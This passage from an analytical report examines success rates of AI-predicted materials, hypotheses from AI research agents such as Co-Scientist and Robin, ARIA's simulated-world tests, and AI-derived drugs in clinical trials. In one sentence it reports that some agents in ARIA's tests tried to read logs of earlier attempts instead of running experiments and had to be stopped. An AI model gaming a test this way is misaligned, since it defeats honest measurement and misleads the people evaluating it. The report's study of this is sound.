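| Gautier | 15 of 16 (94%) | The predicted ordered structure, at an unreported composition |
| A-Lab, corrected | 36 of 57 (63%) | An ordered or partly disordered version, new to the platform |
| Prein | 7 of 16 (44%) | A match to the target, whether or not it was already known |
| Di Gianluca | 3 of 34 (9%) | A predicted ordered structure, new to science |
| Narayan | 0 of 15 (0%) | The target formed |

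The choice of targets can probably explain the gap between Gautier's and Narayan's success rates. Chance can't, since the intervals are 72% to 99% and 0% to 20%, and neither can the definition of success, because Gautier's was strict. Gautier and colleagues stayed within one chemical family, in which three elements combine in equal numbers and share 18 outer electrons. Chemists understand what makes these compounds stable. The predictions also had a lot of room for error, because six of the products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight targets that formed for Di Gianluca and colleagues.

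Narayan and colleagues instead looked at sulfide and selenide systems with no known three-element compound. Such compounds may be unknown because no stable ones form in these systems. Di Gianluca and colleagues' list A, which also covered systems with no known three-element compound, produced nothing either. Montoya and colleagues had predicted new compounds in six oxide systems. They found new compounds in one of the six, but not the ones they had predicted.

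The definition matters more for Prein and colleagues' result. They started from 4.4 million predicted structures and ranked them with a model that estimates whether a laboratory could make each one. After several more filters, including a language model that searched the web for earlier reports, they tried to make 24. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and couldn't be measured. Seven of the other 16 were successes, which is 44% of the samples measured but 29% of those attempted. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that six of the seven had been reported before. The seventh, Y₂MnFeO₆, made up only 3.3% of its sample.

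The most useful base rate for a new prediction comes from compounds in the same chemical family with a similar margin below the hull. If no such rate exists, about 10% seems a reasonable starting point for a new, ordered compound taken from a database without much filtering. The chance of making some version of the target is several times higher.

### GNoME's 2.2 million predictions

GNoME produced the largest set of predicted materials in the field. Merchant and colleagues reported 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases, and 381,000 remained stable when the team also compared the new structures with one another. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

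Researchers making crystals for their own reasons produced matches for 736 of GNoME's 381,000 predictions, or about 0.2%. These matches are good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals. The 0.2% isn't a survival rate, because nobody recorded how often someone tried to make one of the other predicted crystals and failed. We therefore can't tell from the matches what share of the remaining 380,000 would form.

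Cheetham and Seshadri found few credible, new and useful compounds in their spot check, and their results suggest that only a low share are truly new. They matched all ten of their random entries to structure types already in the ICSD, usually after allowing similar elements to mix. TbSmSeO₂, from the smaller list they examined, is listed with terbium and samarium in separate positions. The two have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they would almost certainly mix in a real sample.

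Ten entries are a small sample, but the symmetry of the whole database fits the same explanation. Separating elements that would normally mix makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which cover about a third of its structures, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks one, and it covers about 1% of structures there. Another 11% or so of GNoME's entries are impractical because they contain actinium or another highly radioactive element.

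Cheetham and Seshadri think the overall compositions are credible and expect the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, though finding them will be hard. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a machine-learning model to select 92,310 of 554,054 GNoME candidates (17%) as likely to be makeable. The paper also lists 17 GNoME predictions that match crystals other researchers have made. The model selected only 11 of these, so a rejection by such a model is weak evidence that a compound can't be made.

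Even if only 9% of the 381,000 predictions held up, that would be about 34,000 new compounds. The true figure could be much lower, because GNoME's list includes many compounds of four or more elements, whose elements have more opportunities to mix. Faster laboratories will help test them. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But someone, or some better software, would still need to compare each sample's X-ray pattern with those of the disordered and already known alternatives.

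## Laboratory tests of hypotheses from AI research agents

Research agents also make claims that are broader than a prediction that a molecule binds a protein. For example, one claim is that a glaucoma drug could treat a form of blindness. The best-documented laboratory tests of such claims involve two systems that *Nature* described in May 2026, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. About half of the Co-Scientist proposals that experts chose for testing passed a first experiment in human cells. But there were few experiments, the systems' developers and their collaborators ran them, and most of the successful ideas already had some support in the literature.

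### How an agent arrives at a hypothesis

Both systems are teams of language-model agents with separate jobs. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe the process roughly as follows:

1. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints.
2. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
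3. A second agent criticises each hypothesis and searches for earlier reports of it.
4. A third agent runs a tournament. It compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each one a rating, like a chess player's, that rises with a win and falls with a loss.
5. Other agents combine or repair the best hypotheses and enter the new versions in the tournament. They also pass recurring criticisms back to the earlier agents.
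6. The scientist receives a ranked list with suggested experiments and decides what to test.

In the leukaemia project, writing the goal took a clinician less than an hour and the final selection took about three hours.

The literature search in step 3 makes the reviewing agent much better at recognizing ideas that aren't new. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas that were already published, it scored their novelty at 6.1 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.4 with one. But Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind paywalls, and it has little access to negative results.

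Tournament ratings come from a language model's judgments, so an untested hypothesis can rate highly. Ratings rose the longer Co-Scientist ran, but there is little evidence that experts agree with them. Experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a system would average 2.5 if the experts had no preference, and with only 11 goals the difference could easily be due to chance.

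*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs only the name of a disease as input. Two of its agents search the literature and a third analyses experimental data, so the results of one round of experiments can shape the next round of proposals. A language model ranks the proposals by comparing them in pairs. On average, about seven of the model's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. Some of that agreement comes from the model's instructions, which the developers had written using experts' choices.

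### Co-Scientist's drugs for leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues first had Co-Scientist look for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer. They focused the laboratory tests on acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists read the 30 top-ranked proposals and picked five drugs, favouring those that act on several of the processes behind relapse. The team then added each drug to cells at a range of concentrations and measured how much it inhibited their growth. They used four leukaemia cell lines and, as a control, a line of non-leukaemia blood cells called TK6.

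Three of the five drugs worked: binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, halved growth in three of the leukaemia lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar (nM), but it took a far higher concentration to halve growth in TK6 cells.

These three ideas were not new, and Gottweis and colleagues describe them as candidates with existing evidence. Binimetinib had already been through a phase II trial in AML, where it did little for heavily pretreated patients whose cancers had RAS mutations. So a drug can do very well in this kind of assay and still disappoint in patients. Co-Scientist proposed giving binimetinib to newly diagnosed patients instead, which an experiment on cell lines can't test. In a later analysis in the paper, Co-Scientist recommended it for frail, heavily pretreated patients, who seem very similar to those in the disappointing trial.

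The second test was harder, because Gottweis and colleagues asked for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence in AML. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It blocks a protein called IRE1α, which other researchers had already studied in AML, though not with this drug. Co-Scientist's own review rated the idea as moderately novel.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 that halves growth | Sensitivity compared with the control |
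|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM | 18 times |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM | 1.25 times |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM | – |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM | about a fifth |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM | about a tenth |

The 18-fold difference that Gottweis and colleagues emphasise comes from a single cell line. Two of the four leukaemia lines were harder to suppress than the control, so a dose that worked on them would probably harm other cells first. The team plausibly suggests that KIRA6 works best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells, but one sensitive line is not enough to establish this. The failures of the other two drugs, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, are also uncertain because those results come from MOLM-13, the line least sensitive to KIRA6.

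Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations, which the laboratory tested on two of the cell lines. In MOLM-13, the drugs mostly had a stronger effect together than their separate effects would predict. In KG-1a, this was true of some combinations, but in others the drugs interfered with each other.

Early on, the pathologist Favia Dubyk said that "no legitimate scientist" would take the leukaemia results seriously because Google had released so little information, Futurism reports. The *Nature* paper includes the dose-response curves, which largely answers her criticism. Gottweis and colleagues call the experiments a viability check that can't replace preclinical and clinical studies. The paper still doesn't compare the drugs with ones chosen another way. Plenty of existing drugs stop leukaemia cells from growing in a dish, so without that comparison we can't tell whether three out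 of five is a good result.

### Co-Scientist's targets for liver fibrosis

Few drugs treat liver fibrosis, which is scarring of the liver. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes contribute to it. These changes alter the chemical marks and packaging of DNA that affect which genes are active. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein: HDACs, BRD4 and DNMT1.

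Guan and colleagues tested these drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue they grew from human stem cells. They had engineered the cells to glow when making collagen, the main material of scars. They added each drug together with TGFβ, a protein that triggers scarring, and measured the glow over the following days. They compared the results with those from untreated organoids, organoids with TGFβ alone, and organoids with drugs already known to prevent scarring.

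Two of the three suggestions worked. The HDAC inhibitor vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, blocked scarring without poisoning the cells, and so did all three BRD4 inhibitors the team tried. The DNMT1 inhibitor didn't reduce scarring and was toxic. Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the laboratory work, had picked two other targets from the literature, and neither worked.

Google DeepMind (2026) emphasizes this contrast, but the difference is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses targets better than Peltz does. If two of the five targets would have worked no matter who picked them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time. Peltz may also have been restricted to targets that Co-Scientist hadn't chosen. Inhibitors of one of his targets, EZH2, had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, so either the mouse results or the organoid results are misleading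 about that target.

Google DeepMind also reports that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. That figure measures the drop in the number of affected genes, not the reduction in scarring. TGFβ changed how accessible the DNA was around 636 genes, and adding vorinostat reduced that number by 91%. The BRD4 inhibitor also blocked scarring but reduced the number by only 43%, so the measure is a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

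The novelty of the result is disputed. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said that the drugs were "all well established to be antifibrotic", according to Futurism. Google DeepMind says that only a handful of papers had linked one of them to liver fibrosis, which made it hard to find. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they cite studies in which it calmed scar-forming cells in a dish and reduced fibrosis in rodents. O'Reilly therefore seems right about vorinostat. The earlier studies also make the claim that it reduces fibrosis more credible, because the organoid results match the rodent results.

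The organoids resemble a patient's liver more closely than a layer of identical cells does, but they contain no immune cells, which play a large part in liver disease. Guan and colleagues also gave the drugs at the same time as the trigger. This tests whether a drug prevents scarring, whereas most patients would need one that halts or reverses existing scarring.

### A question with a known answer

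Co-Scientist's third test in biology needed no new experiment. Researchers at Imperial College London had already worked out, but not yet published, how certain pieces of mobile DNA get into so many species of bacteria. The DNA, which can carry antibiotic resistance, uses tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers put the question to Co-Scientist, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis was the same mechanism. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that they deliberately chose a problem they had already explored.

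This is a good design, because the experiments were done without the system and the answer was fixed in advance. However, the answer may have leaked. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), a blog post, relays a New Scientist report that Co-Scientist had been given a 2023 paper by the same team that contained a version of the hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues write that the system had only minimal background information. If New Scientist is right, the result shows that Co-Scientist ranked the correct idea first, but not that it came up with the idea unaided. The test also covered only one question, and the people who chose it knew that it had a neat answer.

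### Robin and ripasudil

FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) is a layer of cells behind the retina that swallow and digest worn-out fragments of the light-sensing cells. This swallowing, called phagocytosis, works less well in people with the disease. Robin reviewed 151 papers, compared ten possible disease mechanisms and recommended looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis. It then proposed 30 existing drugs, and Ghareeb and colleagues tested the five top-ranked candidates, one of which was a pair of drugs.

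The team gave each treatment to a standard line of RPE cells for an hour, while control cells received only DMSO, the solvent. They then added beads that glow only after a cell has swallowed them, and three hours later a machine measured each cell's glow. Phagocytosis increased with Y-27632, which inhibits ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

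Robin's analysis agent found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human scientist found a 1.75-fold increase in the same data. The human analysis had an extra step to remove background glow, but there was too little background to explain the gap. A later account gives the agent's figure as 1.89-fold. The human scientist's figure is the safer one to use. Ripasudil's advantage over Y-27632 is also uncertain, because the team tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a proper comparison would need more doses.

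The number of drugs tested is also unclear. The 2025 preprint describes 15 treatments, but its list of drugs is long enough for 20. FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives ten for the first round instead of five. The discrepancies may have an innocent explanation, such as drugs that served as references, but calculating a survival rate requires the number tested.

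Ghareeb and colleagues state that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before, but much of the idea had already been published. Robin's search had found a paper in which the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in RPE cells from human donors, and researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease. *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues, 2020) had already reported a screen for drugs that increase phagocytosis. Robin added the step from Y-27632, a laboratory chemical, to ripasudil, an approved eye drug of the same class.

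Some people on Twitter called Robin's proposal of ripasudil obvious in retrospect. Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, replied that this was "great" because it meant people believed the idea, and that its obviousness matters less than whether it eventually helps patients. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* also reports the developers' admission that ripasudil was not a "move 37", a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. White has a point, but the experiment is far from showing that ripasudil helps patients. Robin had suggested feeding the cells real fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used beads because they were easier to get. The experiment also lasted only four hours, so it can't show whether more phagocytosis would slow a disease that develops over years.

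The *Nature* version adds a test in RPE stem cells taken directly from human tissue, according to a May 2026 update by Rodriques and colleagues. Using these cells makes the phagocytosis result more believable but adds little evidence about eyesight. The *Nature* version also describes a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cell's daily clock and has never been used in people.

Robin also proposed measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. The activity of ABCA1 tripled. This gene encodes a pump that removes fats from cells, and Ghareeb and colleagues call ABCA1 a possible new drug target. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that ABCA1 matters for the disease. A first step in testing that would be to block the pump and see whether the drug's benefit disappears.

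### Who chose the hypotheses

Rodriques and colleagues describe Robin's intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven". But people decided how many of its drugs to test, replaced the material in the assay and wrote the instructions for the data analysis. In the Co-Scientist projects, experts also chose which proposals to test:

| Test | Proposals to choose from | Who chose | Tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
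| Leukaemia, first round | 30 | Oncologists | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia, second round | – | Experts | 3 | 1 |
| Liver fibrosis | about 15 | Experts | 3 | 2 |
| Robin, first round | 30 | Robin's ranking | 5 | at least 1 |
| Robin, second round | – | FutureHouse | 10 | at least 1 |

Six of the 11 Co-Scientist proposals passed (55%, interval 28% to 79%). This rate measures the system and the experts together. Nobody tested the 25 leukaemia proposals that the oncologists did not choose, so the oncologists may have picked out the only good ones, or their choices may have made no difference. Testing the remaining proposals would help settle this, just as the developers of halicin also tested the molecules that their network had ranked lowest.

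In a figure caption, Gottweis and colleagues describe all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses as verified in "independent" laboratory experiments. Some of the hypotheses failed, so "verified" can only mean "tested". The experiments were also not independent in the sense that matters for validation, because the leukaemia and liver teams included co-authors of the Co-Scientist paper. No outside group appears to have published a repeat of any of the leukaemia, liver or eye results. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that both teams agree their drug candidates need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

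### Tests with a known denominator

The number of ideas proposed and tested is easier to find in computing research, where an agent can run its own experiments. DeepScientist, a system from 2025, generated about 5,000 ideas for improving methods in artificial intelligence and tested about 1,100 of them. Its developers counted 21 that led to real progress, or about 2% of the ideas tested and 0.4% of those generated.

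This is far below Co-Scientist's 55%, but the standards were very different, because DeepScientist had to improve on methods that experts had already worked hard to optimise, whereas a leukaemia drug only had to stop some cells from growing. DeepScientist could also test weak ideas, because a failed test used only computing time. A biology laboratory's success rate might well fall too if it tested 1,100 hypotheses with as little selection.

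The best side-by-side comparison of human and AI ideas is also from computing. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and then wrote a short paper. Reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. The AI ideas had scored higher than the human ones as proposals, but not after they were carried out. If the same is true in biology, an expert's enthusiasm should count for less for an agent's written proposal than for a colleague's. But the model that generated the ideas is now old, and the study measured reviewers' opinions, not whether the ideas were true.

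Simulated worlds allow a more objective score, because the people who build them know the right answers. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five worlds loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. In ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so an agent can't rely on memory to find them. The agent, called Albert, has up to 24 hours to run experiments with three to six simulated instruments and then submits a theory.

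With GPT-5.5 as its model, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the cause-and-effect world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every rule in the cause-and-effect world but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three rules in any of the other three worlds. If every world had five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of 25 (72%) and Gemini at most 16 (64%). Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and newer models may do better.

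These scores are the best of three runs in each world, so a typical run would do worse. More importantly, ARIA didn't penalise wrong rules. An agent that submitted five correct rules and 20 false ones would get full marks, although only 20% of its claims would be true. The scores therefore measure how many of the correct rules an agent can find, but not what share of its claims are true. Counting the false rules from the same runs would give a survival rate.

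ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that some agents tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead of running experiments, and ARIA had to stop them. In a separate task, mixing 40 ingredients to make the best material, Albert got little automatic benefit from being allowed to write its own programs or keep notes on strategy.

### The missing number

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study in which an outside laboratory tested a fixed batch of biological hypotheses from a research agent and reported how many held up. That success rate is the most useful figure the field lacks. The closest is the test of Claude's protein designs, in which contract laboratories measured every design without knowing how Claude had ranked it. But one assay can largely settle whether a protein binds its target, which is a much narrower question than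 whether a drug could treat a disease.

A laboratory could narrow the estimate by testing just 50 proposals. If 25 held up, the interval would run from 37% to 63%, about half as wide as the one for Co-Scientist's 11. The batch would need to include lower-ranked proposals and some written by people, and the laboratory shouldn't know which were which. For now, a proposal that experts have picked from an agent's list has perhaps an even chance of passing a first test in cells, and nobody has measured the rate for proposals that weren't picked.

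## Success rates of AI-derived drugs in clinical trials

A drug that works on cells in a dish still has to pass clinical trials, and most drugs fail them. AI-derived drugs seem to pass Phase I more often than others. The two main analyses found success rates of 88% and 75%, compared with about half for drugs in general. Neither found a clear advantage in Phase II, where a drug first has to show signs of helping patients. But very few AI-derived drugs have completed Phase II, so their true success rate in that phase could be well above or below average.

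### What counts as success

Industry statistics usually count a drug as succeeding in a phase if its developer moves it to the next one. Success in Phase I therefore means that the company started a Phase II trial, and success in Phase III means that it applied for approval. This is easy to count, but it reflects business decisions as well as trial results. A safe drug counts as a failure if the company drops it after Phase I because it ran out of money, and a drug with mediocre results counts as a success if the company continues anyway.

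The most widely used success rates for all drugs come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), which the US trade group BIO produced with two firms. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) gives newer rates for cancer drugs only.

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III and approval | Whole path |
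|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 2011–2020 | 52% | 29% | 52% | 7.9% |
| Cancer drugs, 2017–2025 | 35% | 21% | 56% | 4.1% |

(BIO lists Phase III and the regulator's decision separately, at 58% and 91%.)

Phase II is the hardest step in both rows. The rates for all drugs are a few years old, but they don't seem to have changed much. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* quotes industry averages of 40% to 65% in Phase I and 29% in Phase II, from the financial data company PitchBook. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide success rates held steady in 2025.

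### The first count of AI-derived drugs

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first count of trial outcomes for these drugs. They examined more than 100 companies and found 75 molecules that had entered trials, according to a summary in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* (Lopes, Coletti and colleagues, 2025). By December 2023, 24 of the molecules had completed Phase I, and 21 of those (88%) were successful. Ten had completed Phase II, and four of those (40%) were successful.

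The Wilson interval for the Phase I success rate runs from 69% to 96%. The 52% rate for all drugs is below this range, so the high rate is unlikely to be due to luck alone. The Phase II interval is wide, from 17% to 69%, so the true rate could be lower than the 21% for cancer drugs or twice the 29% for all drugs. If the true rate were 29%, four or more successes out of ten would still happen about a third of the time.

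Commentators have nevertheless drawn different conclusions from these ten molecules. In an opinion piece for ProMarket, Santoro (2026) describes the 40% as a return to the industry's usual rate. PitchBook compares the same 40% with an average of 29% and sees an improvement. They disagree only about the benchmark, and ten results can't show which of them is right.

The figures also measure different things. Jayatunga and colleagues calculated success rates among molecules that had completed a trial, whereas BIO's rates measure how many drugs moved on to the next phase. A drug that does well in Phase I but never advances to Phase II could count as a success for Jayatunga and colleagues and a failure for BIO. If four of the 21 successes went no further, the Phase I rate would be 71%, with an interval from 51% to 85%, which just includes the historical 52%.

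The researchers were affiliated with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), according to Dimensions' *AI discovered drugs and the future of pharma R&D*. BCG sells advice to drug companies, so it has some commercial interest in the subject, though less than a company with its own AI-derived drug.

### What "AI-discovered" covers

Jayatunga and colleagues defined AI-derived drugs broadly. They included new molecules designed with AI, vaccines, existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease, and drugs aimed at a target that AI had found. People may have designed the drugs in the last group without AI.

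*Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a summary of the study, notes that existing drugs repurposed for new diseases dominated the AI pipeline before 2020 and made up about 15% of it by 2023. A repurposed drug has usually been through Phase I already and can often go straight into Phase II. Molecules that had finished Phase II by the end of 2023 must also have entered trials fairly early, when repurposed drugs were most common. Several of the ten may therefore be repurposed drugs, which would make the 40% success rate even weaker evidence about molecules that AI designed.

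No regulator can settle what belongs in the count. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't record whether a developer used AI, as the consultancy IntuitionLabs points out in *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Each count therefore follows its own rules:

| Count | Date | Drugs in the count | Completed Phase I | Completed Phase II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues | December 2023 | 75 | 24 | 10 |
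| Haque and colleagues | December 2025 | 117 | 60 | 8 |
| Medspark, an industry tracker | early 2026 | over 173 | – | – |

The middle row comes from Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues' *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Its figures, as reported by IntuitionLabs, are for completed phases, whether or not they succeeded. The abstract lists fewer drugs that had completed Phase II than Jayatunga and colleagues found two years earlier. That total can't fall over time, so the two teams must have included different drugs or defined completion differently.

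Medspark's tracker gives a total of roughly two dozen AI-derived molecules that had reached trials by late 2023, but Jayatunga and colleagues had already found 75. Perhaps someone mistook the 24 that had completed Phase I for the total. Santoro seems to make the same mistake, describing the BCG analysis as covering about two dozen molecules that had reached trials.

With numbers this small, whether one disputed drug is counted can matter a great deal. The psoriasis drug zasocitinib outperformed an approved competitor in a Phase III trial in June 2026. It came from physics-based modelling against a target that researchers had already validated, and IntuitionLabs' *AI drug discovery FDA approvals* uses it to show how contested the label "AI-derived" is. Whether AI-derived drugs have had a Phase III success may depend on whether physics-based modelling counts as AI.

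### The IQVIA analysis

In 2026, the data company IQVIA made a more careful comparison between "AI-enabled" programmes at small drug companies and programmes at similar companies that hadn't used AI. Over the latest three-year window, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, which Roland calls a substantial advantage over their peers. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II. Too few programmes had finished Phase III to analyse.

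IQVIA checked that AI had contributed to each programme instead of relying on companies' descriptions of themselves. The largest share used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. A smaller share used it to find the target, and a handful used it for both. Some others used it to help choose the disease or patient group.

Roland gives neither the number of programmes nor the success rate of their peers, and says only that the group was "relatively small". IQVIA's full report, *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), is available only under licence. The precision of the 75% depends heavily on the number of programmes. If it came from 15 successes in 20 programmes, the interval would run from 53% to 89%, but if it came from 60 in 80, the interval would be 65% to 83%.

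Roland also argues that AI can't simply be getting weak drugs through Phase I, because then more of them would fail in Phase II. The logic is sound, but a small group of drugs can't test it well. Suppose AI raised the Phase I success rate from 52% to 75%, and every extra drug that passed went on to fail in Phase II. The Phase II success rate would fall from 29% to 20%, or from about nine successes to six in a group of 30 drugs. But nine successes out of 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 48%, so seeing nine wouldn't rule out a drop to 20%.

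The 75% is consistent with Jayatunga and colleagues' 88%, but it isn't fully independent confirmation, since both analyses may well include some of the same drugs.

### Why Phase II tests the idea more than the molecule

A drug can fail because the molecule is bad or because the biological idea behind it is wrong. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, measuring how much of it people can tolerate, how much gets into the blood and how long it stays there. Phase II then tests the idea by checking whether acting on the drug's target changes the disease. K7, the imaginary enzyme blocker, failed this test because blocking its enzyme did little for patients' kidneys. In *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) use this distinction to explain the results for AI-derived drugs, but they note that the sample is small and not random.

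AI has much more data to learn from when it designs molecules than when it chooses which disease targets to pursue. A laboratory can measure within days whether a molecule dissolves, binds its target or poisons liver cells, and chemists have been recording such results for decades. Finding out whether a target matters in a disease can take a trial lasting years. Shaywitz (2026) notes in *AI in Drug R&D* that public databases list more than a million molecules with some known biological activity, but only thousands of drugs have ever reached the market. A model trained on those molecules can become very good at finding active ones without getting much better at finding drugs.

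The division isn't perfect. Phase I can reveal that hitting the target is itself harmful, which is a fault in the idea. A good idea can also fail in Phase II because too little of the drug reached the right tissue, or because the trial was badly designed. Shaywitz mentions both of these possibilities when discussing the work of Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro. So a Phase II failure suggests that the target was wrong but doesn't prove it.

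Shaywitz also co-wrote *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a survey in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* led by Andreas Bender. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that the survey calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and finds that AI-derived drugs meet the same Phase II bottleneck as other drugs. That fairly describes what has been demonstrated so far, but with about ten completed Phase II programmes, a real improvement could have gone unnoticed.

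### Other explanations for the Phase I advantage

Jayatunga and colleagues took the high Phase I success rate as a sign that AI is good at producing molecules with drug-like properties. Their explanation fits the pattern well, but at least four others also fit.

AI companies may choose safer targets. If earlier drugs have hit a target without doing harm, a new molecule aimed at it will probably be tolerable too. The largest group of IQVIA's programmes typically aimed at known targets, though Roland doesn't say whether earlier drugs had shown those targets to be safe. Other drug companies also like familiar targets. Shaywitz cites Koller's finding that about a quarter of all drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets. Target choice can therefore explain the advantage only if AI companies stick to familiar targets even more than their rivals do. An earlier BCG study, *AI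 Drug Discovery*, found detailed information on targets for only about a quarter of AI companies' programmes, so this comparison is difficult to make from outside.

Familiar targets should also help in Phase II, at least if earlier drugs against them have worked, so the lack of a clear Phase II advantage is weak evidence against familiar targets as the explanation for the high Phase I rate. The same objection applies to PitchBook's suggestion that the rate reflects "improved target selection", since better targets should mainly raise success rates in Phase II.

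Another possibility is that the counts miss failures. Companies announce a new trial promptly but often say nothing when they drop a drug. Suppose 20 drugs finish Phase I in the same month and ten will go on to Phase II. If companies announce the ten new trials within six months but take 18 months to disclose the ten failures, someone who counts after a year will find ten successes and no failures. This matters more in a young field, where most results are recent.

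Some failures are also hard to classify. Accounts differ on the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, which its developer dropped after Phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports a favourable safety profile, while IntuitionLabs reports that the drug "failed to meet the study's criteria". An analyst who doesn't count business decisions as failures might therefore leave this drug out, while one who simply counts the drugs that advanced to the next phase would record it as a failure.

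The way drugs are labelled as AI-derived can also bias the count. Most information about how a company found its drug comes from the company itself, which has reason to advertise AI's role while the drug is doing well and to stop mentioning it if the drug fails. The earlier BCG study allowed for over-reporting by AI companies when it compared pipelines. IQVIA's vetting should remove drugs whose AI role was exaggerated, but it can't easily find failed drugs whose developers never publicised their use of AI.

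Finally, a large company with 50 drugs can drop one after a mediocre Phase I trial, but a small company with only one drug may have to start Phase II or close. This would raise small companies' Phase I success rate and lower their Phase II rate, which is the pattern that people attribute to AI. It could account for part of the gap between Jayatunga and colleagues' 88% and the industry average, but it explains IQVIA's result poorly, because IQVIA compared small companies with other small companies.

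The mix of diseases probably doesn't explain the higher success rate of AI-derived drugs. Cancer drugs succeed in Phase I only 35% of the time, and IntuitionLabs' survey found that AI companies work heavily on cancer, so a comparison that doesn't adjust for disease should make AI-derived drugs look worse.

Different evidence would test each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
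|---|---|
| Better-behaved molecules | Fewer AI-derived drugs stop because of toxicity or poor absorption, even against the same targets |
| Safer targets | The advantage disappears when analysts compare drugs against the same targets |
| Missing failures | The rate falls when analysts follow every drug that entered Phase I for a fixed number of years |
| Selective labelling | The rate is lower among drugs that analysts classified as AI-derived before the trial began |
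| Small-company behaviour | Small companies that don't use AI have the same rates |

IQVIA has done a version of the last comparison, and the AI-enabled programmes still did better. It therefore seems more likely than not that some of the Phase I advantage is real, though the real part is probably smaller than the gap between 88% and 52%.

Almost enough AI-enabled drugs have completed Phase I for a better study of that phase. The study would need about 70 drugs in each group to have 80% power to detect a difference between success rates of 75% and 52%, and Haque and colleagues found 60 AI-enabled drugs that had completed the phase. A similar study of Phase II will take much longer to become possible, because detecting a difference between 40% and 29% would require about 290 drugs in each group.

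### How much human genetic evidence helps

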